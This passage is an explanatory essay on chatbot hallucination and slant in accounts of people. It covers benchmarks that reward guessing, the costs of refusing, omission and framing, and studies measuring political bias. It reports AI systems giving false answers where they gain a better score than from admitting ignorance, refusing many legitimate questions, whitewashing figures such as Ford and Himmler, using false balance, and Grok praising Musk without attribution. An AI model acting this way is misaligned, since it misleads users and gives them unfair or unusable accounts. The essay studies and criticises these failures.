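where *N* is the number of training statements and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With 100 million statements and perfect calibration, the limit is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or about 18 percent. The theorem holds with at least 99 percent probability. The same paper proves that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20 percent, so the limit is close to the best that such a model can do.

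In the theorem, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many other facts are missing from it. The model may still remember many of the facts that appear once.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which left out questions and "I don't know" replies. According to *Innovation* (2026), that bound rules nothing out when the training text is very large, unless one assumes something about how regular the probabilities of facts are. The 2025 version includes "I don't know" replies and shows that the limit remains even when they are added to the training text.

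The third premise probably makes the estimate too low for questions about local figures. Residents of a town ask about their mayor much more often than the web as a whole mentions him, so more of their questions concern missing facts. The second premise suits facts like a birthday or the date of a trial, but it fits badly when a model can infer a fact from general patterns, such as that a mayor chaired council meetings.

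The argument also does not show that chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know." Such a program would not be calibrated, but fine-tuned models don't have to be either. In principle, fine-tuning could teach a model to stop guessing.

### How grading rewards guessing

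Kalai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has not stopped models from guessing because developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks that reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know 700 of 1,000 birthdays. One declines the remaining 300 questions and scores 700. The other guesses, gets about one right, and scores about 701. It ranks higher, although it has given about 299 false answers.

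Real models show the same pattern. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) was slightly lower.

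They propose telling the model in advance how many points a wrong answer loses. If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 75 percent chance of being right. Under these rules, the cautious model in the birthday example still scores 700, while the one that guesses falls to about −197.

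In an experiment with 4,326 questions, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

This is good evidence that common benchmarks favour guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause most of the guessing in commercial chatbots, because the researchers did not measure how closely developers follow benchmark scores when training models.

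The argument also does not establish how often a chatbot that searches the web will be wrong. The 20 percent in the birthday example applies to a base model that has to rely on its training. If a search finds the right obituary, the model does not need to have stored the date. The point about grading still applies when the search finds nothing, since a guess scores better than admitting ignorance. Because the argument assumes that the training text is true, it cannot be used to estimate the harm from false claims on a campaign page or family website.

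### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of what models can recall without search tools. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, although only 10 percent of its replies were false.

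Current models differ widely on this measure. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave a rate of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

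The published scores also show that guessing adds both correct and false answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68 percent of questions right. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, and the same arithmetic gives it about 59 percent right and fewer than 5 percent wrong. Out of every 100 questions, Claude gave about 9 more correct answers than Gemini and about 17 more false ones. Developers evidently have a good deal of control over how often their models guess.

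None of these rates comes from a test on politicians, and a chatbot that searches may do better. But they show why guessing does more harm to obscure people. Suppose a model guesses on half the questions it cannot answer correctly. It will make 5 false statements per 100 questions about a senator if it can answer 90 percent of them, and 40 per 100 about Mayor X if it can answer only 20 percent.

### What declining to answer costs

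The obvious remedy is for chatbots to decline more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test on general encyclopedia subjects, shows that this can reduce false descriptions without reducing correct ones. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8 percent of the subjects correctly. Llama declined far more of the rest and gave false descriptions of 30 percent, compared with Gemma's 59 percent.

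Other models refused so many questions that they were of limited use. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each refused about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench*. Some of those refusals may have concerned facts the models had stored but failed to recall, which Calderon and colleagues found to be a common problem in their tests.

A voter loses little when a chatbot refuses to answer questions about a senator, because newspapers and reference works provide the same information. For a town council candidate, the chatbot may be the only source a voter has time to consult. Caution could also favour incumbents. In a race between a long-serving mayor and a newcomer, a chatbot that answers only when it has good information would describe the mayor but not the challenger. This is better than inventing a criminal record for the challenger, but it gives the candidates unequal publicity.

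A refusal can be more useful if it tells the reader where to look, which *KGHaluBench* calls "constructive abstention". For Mayor X, the chatbot could suggest the town archive, the regional newspaper and, if it knows which one, the court that tried him. Anything the chatbot adds must also be accurate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist and examined 64 refusals. In 23 of these, the model added specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of the 64 contained false information. A chatbot might say that it knows nothing about X and then name the wrong person as mayor in 1975.

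A chatbot can also state only the claims it has good grounds for. It would then leave out the false story about X's health without refusing the whole question. But the claims with the most support are the ones that many pages repeat. The town's website, his obituary and local guidebooks may all mention the ring road and the swimming pool, while only a few old newspaper reports mention the conviction. A chatbot that kept only the best-supported claims could therefore leave out the conviction.

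## When true statements add up to a slanted account

Slant, a consistent tilt for or against a person, can take several forms even when every statement is true. The most obvious is omission. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a guide to identifying bias that covers several kinds of omission, such as picking only the facts that suit one story or leaving out background that a reader needs to understand an event. For example, if an appeal court had quashed X's conviction, an account that mentioned only the trial would be slanted against him.

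An account can also include the conviction but bury it in half a sentence after a long passage on public works. Summarising can create this slant by emphasis unintentionally. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that model-written summaries leaned too heavily on the beginning of the source text in about 6 percent of cases. A chronological biography puts the trial near the end, so a summary of this kind may underplay it. The paper also found that in about 22 percent of cases the summary was noticeably more positive or negative than its source.

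A euphemism such as "X left office after a legal dispute" states a fact in softer words. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) studies how word choice guides a reader's interpretation of the same facts. Several of the models it tested used such framing in news summaries more often than human writers did, even on science and public health.

A chatbot that writes "X was a visionary" without attribution presents an admirer's opinion as its own. If it instead writes "His party called him a visionary," readers can check whether the party said so. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has praised Musk without attribution.

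False balance presents a settled fact as an open dispute. If a court has found that X took money from a contractor, writing "Some believe X took money from a contractor, while others disagree" makes the denial seem more credible than it is. Claude did this when it described the Georgia fraud allegations as "a complex political issue." Giving both sides is good reporting when the question is still open.

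Omission is especially hard to detect because nothing in the text points to it. *MABPD* (2026) describes an automated system for finding bias in news articles that missed 341 biased articles in a set of 4,121. The researchers read 100 of the misses and attributed 46 to omission, more than to any other cause. The system could have detected a missing fact only if it already had that information, and the same is true of a resident who asks a chatbot about a local figure.

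### Ten facts about Mayor X

Suppose a local historian has gone through the archives and found ten facts about X that a short account might include.

| Creditable | Discreditable |
|---|---|
| Built the ring road | Convicted of taking money from a contractor |
| Opened the swimming pool | Let the ring road run to twice its budget |
| Founded the town library | Gave his brother-in-law a council job |
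| Brought a secondary school to the town | Missed a third of council meetings in his last year |
| Cut the town's debt | |
| Opened council meetings to the public | |

A simple way to score an account for slant is to take the share of the creditable facts it includes and subtract the share of the discreditable facts it includes. The score runs from +1 (all the creditable facts and none of the discreditable ones) to −1 (the reverse).

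Account A includes five of the six creditable facts and none of the four discreditable ones, so it scores 5/6 − 0/4 = 0.83. Account B includes three creditable facts and two discreditable ones, so it scores 3/6 − 2/4 = 0.

B scores zero even though it contains more praise than blame, because the record also contains more praise than blame. A fair account of someone with one achievement and nine scandals would be mostly unfavourable. But a score of zero does not guarantee fairness. The single sentence "X was mayor from 1971 to 1983" also scores zero, because it includes nothing from either column.

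The bigger problem is that the score counts all facts equally. B's two discreditable facts could be the overspending and the missed meetings, and B would then get a perfect score of zero without mentioning the conviction. One can try to fix this by weighting the facts. If the conviction counts as much as seven ordinary facts, the discreditable column totals 10, and B without the conviction scores 3/6 − 2/10 = 0.3 in X's favour. If B mentions the conviction and the overspending instead, it scores 3/6 − 8/10 = −0.3.

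With these weights, an account that mentions three achievements and, on the negative side, only the conviction would score −0.2, though many readers would consider it fair. Someone also has to choose the number seven. The score ignores order and wording, so "a legal dispute" might count as a mention of the trial. The favourability scores that researchers use are meant to capture wording as well.

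### When a chatbot plays the person

In January 2023, an app called Historical Figures drew wide attention for letting users chat with simulations of some 20,000 people from history. Its developer, Sidhant Chadda, built it on OpenAI's early model GPT-3 and presented it as an educational tool. According to The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*, University of Pennsylvania researcher Zane Cooper asked the simulated Henry Ford about antisemitism, and the simulation replied that Ford's reputation as an antisemite was based on "a few isolated incidents".

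Ford's newspaper, *The Dearborn Independent*, published antisemitic articles for years in the 1920s. Even The Henry Ford, the museum that bears his name, states in *Henry Ford and Anti-Semitism* that hate groups still cite this material. The reply therefore goes beyond euphemism and is close to a factual error.

Other simulations were just as apologetic. Cooper told The Washington Post that it was as if all the figures had "hired the same PR consultants". Futurism reported that the simulated Heinrich Himmler expressed regret for his crimes, and that Andrew Jackson was portrayed as a champion of racial equality, although the real Jackson owned nearly 100 slaves.

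Chadda's defence in the conservative outlet The Daily Wire was that real people are not always honest and that a politician will give a political answer. This is plausible for Ford, because a good imitation would sound like him and he might well have played down what he published. He also apologised publicly in 1927, so the simulation had some basis for expressing regret elsewhere in the chat. But the defence does not work for Himmler, who never showed such remorse. The model is a likelier cause. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023) reports that when a Reddit user pointed out that GPT-3 flags controversial content, the developer acknowledged this as a limitation.

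Someone who asks "Who was Henry Ford?" wants a description, which has to meet a different standard from a character speaking in the first person. A description can report that Ford made light of the articles and then state how many years they ran, but a character speaking as Ford has no natural place to add how long they ran. The app is therefore weak evidence about how chatbots describe people. Cooper also chose the subject because he expected the app to fail on it. He assumed that a question about the assembly line would get a stock answer like Wikipedia's.

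A later case shows how instructions can cause the same omission. SchoolAI, an American company, offered schools a chatbot that played Anne Frank. Asked who had killed her, it said she had died of illness in a concentration camp, then talked about building a better future. This was true but left out the Nazis. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that the historian Henrik Schönemann got a reply that began "Instead of focusing on blame".

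SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) traces the problem to the company's own prompts, which told the chatbot to be brief, stay in character and keep to the theme of the lesson. The company found nothing in them that directly played down the Holocaust. It fixed the problem by letting the chatbot step out of the role, and the new answer adds a bracketed note that names the Nazi regime.

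### What experts in 15 countries found

The largest expert test of such omissions covers political topics rather than individual people. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Media and Journalism Research Center, examined the free versions of eight chatbots during 2025. The researchers chose two topics in each of 15 countries, such as the military dictatorship in Argentina and political corruption in Spain, and asked short, neutral questions in English and local languages.

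One group of experts wrote or checked a one-paragraph description of each topic. A second group used those paragraphs for orientation and graded the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality (no partisan language), factuality, balance (fair inclusion of the relevant sides and facts) and tone. Because the groups were separate, nobody graded answers against a paragraph they had written or checked.

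The chatbots did well overall, averaging near or above 4 in most countries. The researchers consider the answers more neutral than many texts by human authors. Average neutrality scores ranged from 3.75 to 4.69 across countries. Balance scores were lower, falling to 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India, so an answer can evidently sound impartial and still leave out a good deal.

Chatbot answers often leave out scandals. On Romanian health care, the chatbots correctly described low spending, staff shortages and informal payments, but largely omitted the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate Romanian coverage. On Spanish corruption, they were somewhat better at describing party-funding scandals in general than at naming the cases that shaped public debate. Most gave a correct outline of Argentina's dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, but some answers were so general that they blurred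 the differences between victims, perpetrators and bystanders.

Omissions like these usually favour whoever was in charge. If chatbots treat people as they treat topics, they will describe a minister's reforms but leave out the minister's trial. The study did not test this. Only one of its 30 topics names a person, Indonesia's former president Joko Widodo. Its title, "Jokowi clinging to power", is not neutral, and the findings do not discuss the answers about him.

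Topics on historical memory and corruption averaged 3.98, compared with 4.13 for social policy, and their main weakness was balance. That 0.15-point gap is small on a five-point scale, and Dragomir and colleagues concede that another panel might have scored balance differently. The experts' written comments are better evidence than the gap because they identify the missing facts.

### Objections from historians and local experts

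Historians and local writers have also published their own tests. One of the closest to the case of Mayor X is *Guest post* (2023), on a blog about South Dakota's governors. The blogger had ChatGPT write 500 words on Peter Norbeck, governor from 1917 to 1921 and later a senator. The result was titled "The Visionary Architect of South Dakota's Progress".

The blogger listed about half a dozen errors, several of which flattered Norbeck. ChatGPT credited him with founding the state historical society, which another governor founded, and with helping to pass a 1916 law that was enacted before he reached the Senate. It never mentioned that he was a progressive who wanted state-owned enterprises, which some readers today might hold against him. But not all the omissions favored him, since it also left out real achievements, such as his work for Badlands National Monument.

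The blogger corrected the date of Norbeck's first term in the state senate but accepted "visionary" as a description of him, and called the title and introduction "well-stated". The description may be fair, or the blogger may have accepted it readily because they already shared that view of Norbeck. The request for a post on a state-history blog also invited a celebratory tone.

In a broader test, political scientists asked 17 experts to rate profiles of their own states that ChatGPT wrote in June 2023 (Finn, Bell and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing ChatGPT as a Tool for Research*). The average score out of 10 was 6.9 for history and 6.1 for politics. The Virginia expert found nothing inaccurate in the history but called it "very much incomplete, even for a brief overview".

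Newer chatbots seem more reliable on basic facts. In August 2026 the Hungarian historian Gyula Szvák published *Jó történész-e a mesterséges intelligencia?*, for which he asked six of them for a portrait of Stepan Veselovsky, a Russian historian who kept his professional integrity under Stalin. He then had ChatGPT compare the portraits. All six described Veselovsky as important and identified his main fields, differing mostly in selection and emphasis. Szvák found them surprisingly alike because they repeated the claims most common in the international literature. A reader who checks one chatbot against another may therefore find the same selection of claims in both.

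In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. It named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author, but it also led her to a real mention of the book in Goebbels' diary. In a later session, it denied that the diary mentioned the book. In a third, it offered a "scholarly" link to what was actually a neo-Nazi edition, with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr. Waddington caught these problems only because she already knew the subject.

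Some objections are in the opposite direction. In *AI Creates New Jonestown Fictions*, a contributor to an archive on Jim Jones's community asked ChatGPT whether people had found the place frightening before the mass deaths of 1978. It said yes and described surveillance and intimidation. Thinking of the letters that residents had written home, the contributor challenged the answer. Other complaints are about missing information rather than slant. For example, The Roanoke Rambler found that the city's own chatbot in Roanoke, Virginia, could not name the mayor.

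These cases are weak evidence of slant towards local figures. Most come from one writer with a handful of answers, the two American tests used models from 2023, and satisfied readers seldom write about the answers they get. None of the writers checked whether the same chatbot treats comparable people differently, and no case involves a chatbot omitting a local politician's conviction. The cases do show that informed readers can point to specific missing facts.

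### The argument that no account is neutral

A sceptic could reply that those readers merely have different interests from the chatbot's. The historian Ekaterina Babintseva, criticising the Historical Figures app, told PopSci: "There are histories. There is no one narrative" (PopSci's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous*). Her complaint was that chatbots hide how they arrive at their version. But one can build a more radical argument on the same thought:

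1. A short account of a person has to leave out most of what historians know.
2. Deciding what to keep requires a judgment about what matters.
3. Such judgments depend on values, and reasonable people hold different ones.
4. So no selection of facts is neutral.
5. An account is slanted only if it departs from a neutral one.
6. So nobody can show that an account is slanted.

The first two steps are hard to deny, and Winston Churchill's legacy supports the third. An admirer might give most of a 150-word account to 1940, when Churchill kept Britain in the war against Germany. A critic might want as much space for his hostility to Indian self-government and for the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people. Historians still disagree about how far his government's decisions made the famine worse. The sceptic is right that a chatbot has no method for determining how many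 of the 150 words each subject deserves.

But the admirer and the critic agree on some things. Both would reject an account that left out the war. An admirer who considers Churchill blameless for the famine can still accept a sentence saying that historians dispute his part in it.

The argument is much weaker for X's conviction. His defenders may think that the trial was unfair, or that the ring road matters more than the money, but they cannot argue either point without mentioning the trial. In the weighted score, a defender might count the conviction as two ordinary facts and a critic as ten. Account B without the conviction favours X under either weight, and would under any weight above one. People can therefore disagree about how much a fact matters and still agree on which side its omission favours.

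So the fourth step is too strong, because reasonable people differ over only some selections. The fifth step is also wrong, because one can show slant without a neutral account for comparison. If a chatbot regularly mentions the convictions of one party's mayors and skips similar convictions of the other's, it is slanted, whatever the ideal biography would look like. Tests with paired prompts are based on this idea.

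Fair-minded people can often agree on which facts an account must contain even when they disagree about the verdict, and that agreement can serve as a modest standard. German cities have had to apply something like it to street signs, where an account of a person may be a single line. Karlsruhe used to describe Ernst Moritz Arndt as a "writer, poet". The new text in City of Karlsruhe's *Anpassung der Kommentierung von Straßennamen* adds both favourable and unfavourable facts without stating a verdict. It calls him a writer and a pioneer of democracy who also expressed nationalist, antisemitic and anti-French ideas.

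*Abschlussbericht* (Herrmann, 2021), the final report of another German street-name commission, separates the facts from the verdict more formally. A green rating means nothing in the person's past is troubling. Yellow means the person's past is partly tainted, so the city should keep the name but inform the public. Red means the commission proposes a new name. The members agreed on only some cases, but two people who disagree about renaming a street can both want the sign to explain who the person was.

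One could ask X's admirers and his critics separately which facts a chatbot's 150-word account of him needs. The chatbot would have to include the facts that both groups list. It could leave out a claim that only one group lists, or include it and say who makes it.

This method can miss a fact that neither side thinks to list. Karlsruhe's old signs left out Arndt's antisemitism, and an earlier generation of admirers and critics might have left it out too. Once nobody in X's town remembers the trial, both lists could omit the conviction.

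## How slant towards public figures is measured

A list of required facts can show what one chatbot's account of a mayor leaves out, but to find out whether chatbots favour one party's politicians or one country's leaders, researchers have to score thousands of answers. Some have a model describe people and then rate the descriptions. Others put different names into the same sentence, or send a model pairs of requests that differ only in political direction. The results sometimes conflict, partly because these methods measure different things.

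### Describing people and rating the descriptions

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 politicians, activists, writers and other prominent people, in up to six languages. They started with a request any user might make, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude's description mentioned that some people see Snowden as a hero and others as a traitor, and Claude rated it neutral.

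The researchers used this indirect method because, in pilot tests, models often refused to evaluate a person morally when asked to. They refused much less often when the text seemed to come from a stranger.

Buyl and colleagues converted the labels to equally spaced numbers, from 0 for "very negative" through 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to 1 for "very positive". They had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61, such as support for the European Union or involvement in corruption. They then averaged each model's scores for the people who shared a tag. If a model's descriptions of four environmentalists are positive, positive, neutral and very positive, its average for environmentalists is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. Each model therefore had a profile of 61 averages in each language it supported. Only six of the models supported all six languages,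 so there were 68 profiles rather than 114.

A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the directions in which such profiles differ most. The first direction accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation and ran from progressive and pluralist to conservative and nationalist. The second accounted for 11.3 percent and separated profiles critical of China from those that favoured free markets and a world with several centres of power.

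The scores depended on the language of the question and where the developer was based. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Among the American models, Google's Gemini gave higher scores to people with progressive tags, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

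These comparisons cover models from late 2024. Buyl and colleagues decline to say which models are biased because, in their view, there is no neutral point to measure from.

A more practical weakness is that each model rated its own prose. A model that wrote a warm description and accurately rated it as positive could get the same 0.75 as one that wrote a dry description but rated it as positive because it associates the name with good things. Users of the two models would read quite different texts. Buyl and colleagues accept this and treat the description and the rating together as the model's position. A study mainly concerned with what users read would need the same outside judge for every model.

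The study also excludes people like Mayor X, because it covers only people with a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. GPT-4o compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary to screen out refusals and descriptions of the wrong person. This is sensible, because an invented biography reveals little about how a model treats the real person. But invented biographies are common for obscure people, so a similar study of mayors might have to discard much of its data.

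### Swapping the name in a sentence

Descriptions of two politicians differ partly because the politicians did different things. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, avoid this problem by changing only the name in a fixed text. They took 450 sentences from European news articles, split equally between positive, neutral and negative towards the person mentioned. They left out sentences that only made sense for the original person, such as one about Angela Merkel's coalition talks. Then they inserted the names of 1,319 politicians and had seven models classify each sentence's sentiment towards the person named. With translations into six languages, this produced nearly 25 million judgments.

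In an invented example, a model rates four sentences about politicians A and B, scoring each +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative.

| Sentence | With A's name | With B's name |
|---|---|---|
| "___ helped to settle the dispute despite a small budget." | +1 | 0 |
| "The minister telephoned ___ on Monday." | 0 | 0 |
| "Residents accused ___ of ignoring them." | −1 | −1 |
| "___ has finally published the accounts." | +1 | −1 |
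| **Average** | **0.25** | **−0.5** |

The gap is 0.75 in A's favour. Since the sentences are identical, the difference must come from the names.

Elbouanani and colleagues also calculate an inconsistency score, which shows how much the names matter overall:

inconsistency = (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₘ) / *m*

Here *m* is the number of sentences and *H* is the entropy of the labels that one sentence receives, a standard measure of how mixed they are. *H* is 0 if every name gets the same label, 1 bit if the names split evenly between two labels, and about 0.72 if they split 80 to 20. In the example, the first and last sentences have an entropy of 1 and the others 0, so the inconsistency is 0.5. Swapping the two labels for the last sentence would leave the inconsistency at 0.5 but put B ahead by 0.25. The inconsistency score therefore shows that names affect the ratings but not whom the ratings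 favour, so the researchers also report averages by political group.

Those averages were higher for left, centre-left and centrist politicians and lower for right-wing and especially far-right ones. The pattern appeared in all six languages but was weaker in Russian, Arabic and Chinese than in English, French and Spanish. The Italian anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone had one of the highest individual scores, at +0.14, and John F. Kennedy scored +0.13. Donald Trump scored −0.23, Marine Le Pen −0.28, Stalin −0.34 and Hitler −0.81.

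The names affected larger models more. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen with 72 billion showed stronger tilts than their 8 and 7 billion parameter versions, and the larger Qwen's ratings also agreed more closely across languages. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the implicit patterns in their training text. This seems plausible, since larger models also retain more facts about individuals, but two pairs of models are not much evidence.

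As a remedy, the researchers replaced each politician's name with an invented one that suggested the same sex, birth year and country. Most of the political differences disappeared, and in most cases the ratings became slightly more accurate. Smaller differences remained. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. The replacement helps someone who uses a model to sort news articles, but not a resident asking about a particular mayor, because that question depends on the mayor's name.

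The test also measures how models interpret text about politicians, not how they write about them. A model that interprets a newspaper sentence more negatively when it contains Le Pen's name may still write a balanced biography of her. The effect nearly disappears with invented names, which suggests that this method would find little slant towards a mayor about whom the model has little information. A chatbot could still give a slanted account of him by copying his party's website.

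### Asking for a verdict

Other researchers ask for an opinion outright. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, adapted 39 questions from opinion surveys, such as whether a leader "can get things done", and put them to eight models about the leaders of 197 countries. The models had to answer on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers rescaled each answer *x* with the formula

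*s* = (*x* − 2.5) / 1.5

so that strong disapproval counts as −1, disapproval as −0.33, approval as 0.33 and strong approval as 1. The average over the 39 questions is the leader's favourability score, which they call FavScore. If a model answers "approve" to 30 questions and "disapprove" to 9, the leader scores 0.18.

In English, the models generally gave authoritarian leaders low scores. But the scale has no midpoint, so a model with almost no information about a small country's new prime minister still has to lean one way. Some questions, such as whether thinking about the leader evokes fear, also make little sense for a computer program.

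Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, showed six models two sentences that differed only in the American or Indian leader or party named, and made them choose the more plausible one. For the American parties, the models linked the positive statement with Democrats 600 times and with Republicans 48 times. They linked the negative statement with Republicans 580 times and with Democrats 43 times.

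The forced-choice format probably exaggerates the gap. Suppose a model gives one party's sentence a 51 percent chance of being more plausible and the other party's 49 percent. If it always reports the more likely option, it will choose the same party every time, and a tiny preference will look like total partisanship. Rozado (2025) adds in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that people seldom use chatbots this way, so forced choices are a poor guide to what users see.

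Some evidence suggests that free answers tilt in the same direction but less sharply. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On neutral questions, the average sentiment score was positive for both, at 0.300 for Biden and 0.117 for Trump. The models were also more likely to refuse to discuss the drawbacks of Biden's policies and the merits of Trump's. The scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but this gap looks much smaller than the 600 to 48 result from the forced choices.

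### Paired prompts about policies

The best-known tests by AI companies cover policies and cultural disputes rather than people. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has one neutral question, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and two in emotionally charged language. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins with the claim that the country is "being invaded".

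A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, more on charged questions, and the most on charged liberal ones.

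OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That share looks small mainly because the total includes replies about subjects such as recipes and computer code. If only one reply in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 10 percent of the political ones. The evaluation also leaves out web search, although the pages a chatbot finds probably shape much of what it writes about a local politician.

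Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 mostly American topics. The prompts in each pair take opposite sides. For instance, one might request an argument for the Democrats' health policy and the other an argument for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The main measure, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which both answers were about equally helpful and well supported. A pair fails if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points.

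In Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. The comparison may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompts and GPT-5 without one, and it found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. However, Gemini scored highest without a system prompt.

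All these models have since been replaced. The method is still useful because it only requires comparing two answers, not defining an ideal one. It is harder to apply to answers about people. Two essays on opposite sides of a tax debate should be about equally good, but honest accounts of two mayors may have to be very different if one went to jail and the other didn't.

### Swapping countries in the same war

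Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, avoid that difficulty by inventing the events. Their test covers countries, but its design would also suit politicians. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. In one version Russia might attack Ukraine, and in the other Ukraine attacks Russia in the same way. They asked models to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor and defend the victim.

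A judge model compared the two answers in each pair for differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. It scored each of the five from 0 to 3, so a pair's total could range from 0 (equal treatment) to 15. The study covers seven models that anyone can download, with 800 pairs for each, or 5,600 in total.

Any two long answers differ somewhat, even without bias, so Abboud and colleagues included as controls invented countries and pairs of real countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany. Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less equally than the controls. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma to 2.11 for the smaller of two Qwen models.

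In another check, the researchers changed only the opening sentence of the prompt and kept the countries in place. Argument depth then differed by 0.94 points on the 0 to 3 scale, compared with 1.18 when they swapped countries in conflict. So most of the 1.18-point difference, which could easily have been reported as political bias, was ordinary variation.

Refusals complicated the scores too. In 22.3 percent of the pairs involving conflict or tension, the smaller Qwen model rejected a scenario as untrue for one country but accepted the mirrored version. Leaving out pairs with a rejected scenario reduced its average score from 4.96 to 3.27. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. A chatbot that refused to discuss a mayor with any resident would score as perfectly fair on such a measure.

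### The Washington Post's test of six chatbots

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and counted how often an answer contained arguments from only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
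| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 percent of its answers, and Claude in the other 57 percent. GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Grok gave purely right-leaning answers more often than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Arya also leaned left, although the right-wing platform Gab advertises it as built on conservative principles.

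*Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a test on controversial political matters. The reported examples include taxes on the wealthy, health insurance and the death penalty, and none concerns how a chatbot describes a politician. The Decoder objects to sorting every answer into left and right, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with the scientific consensus or human rights. Requiring chatbots to present both sides of such questions could produce false balance.

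These results look very different from Anthropic's, in which Claude and Grok were even-handed about 95 percent of the time. The models were newer, but the tests also measured different things, so a chatbot could easily do well on one and badly on the other. Anthropic's test mainly shows whether a chatbot helps both sides equally when asked, while the Post's shows which arguments it offers when nobody has asked for a particular side.

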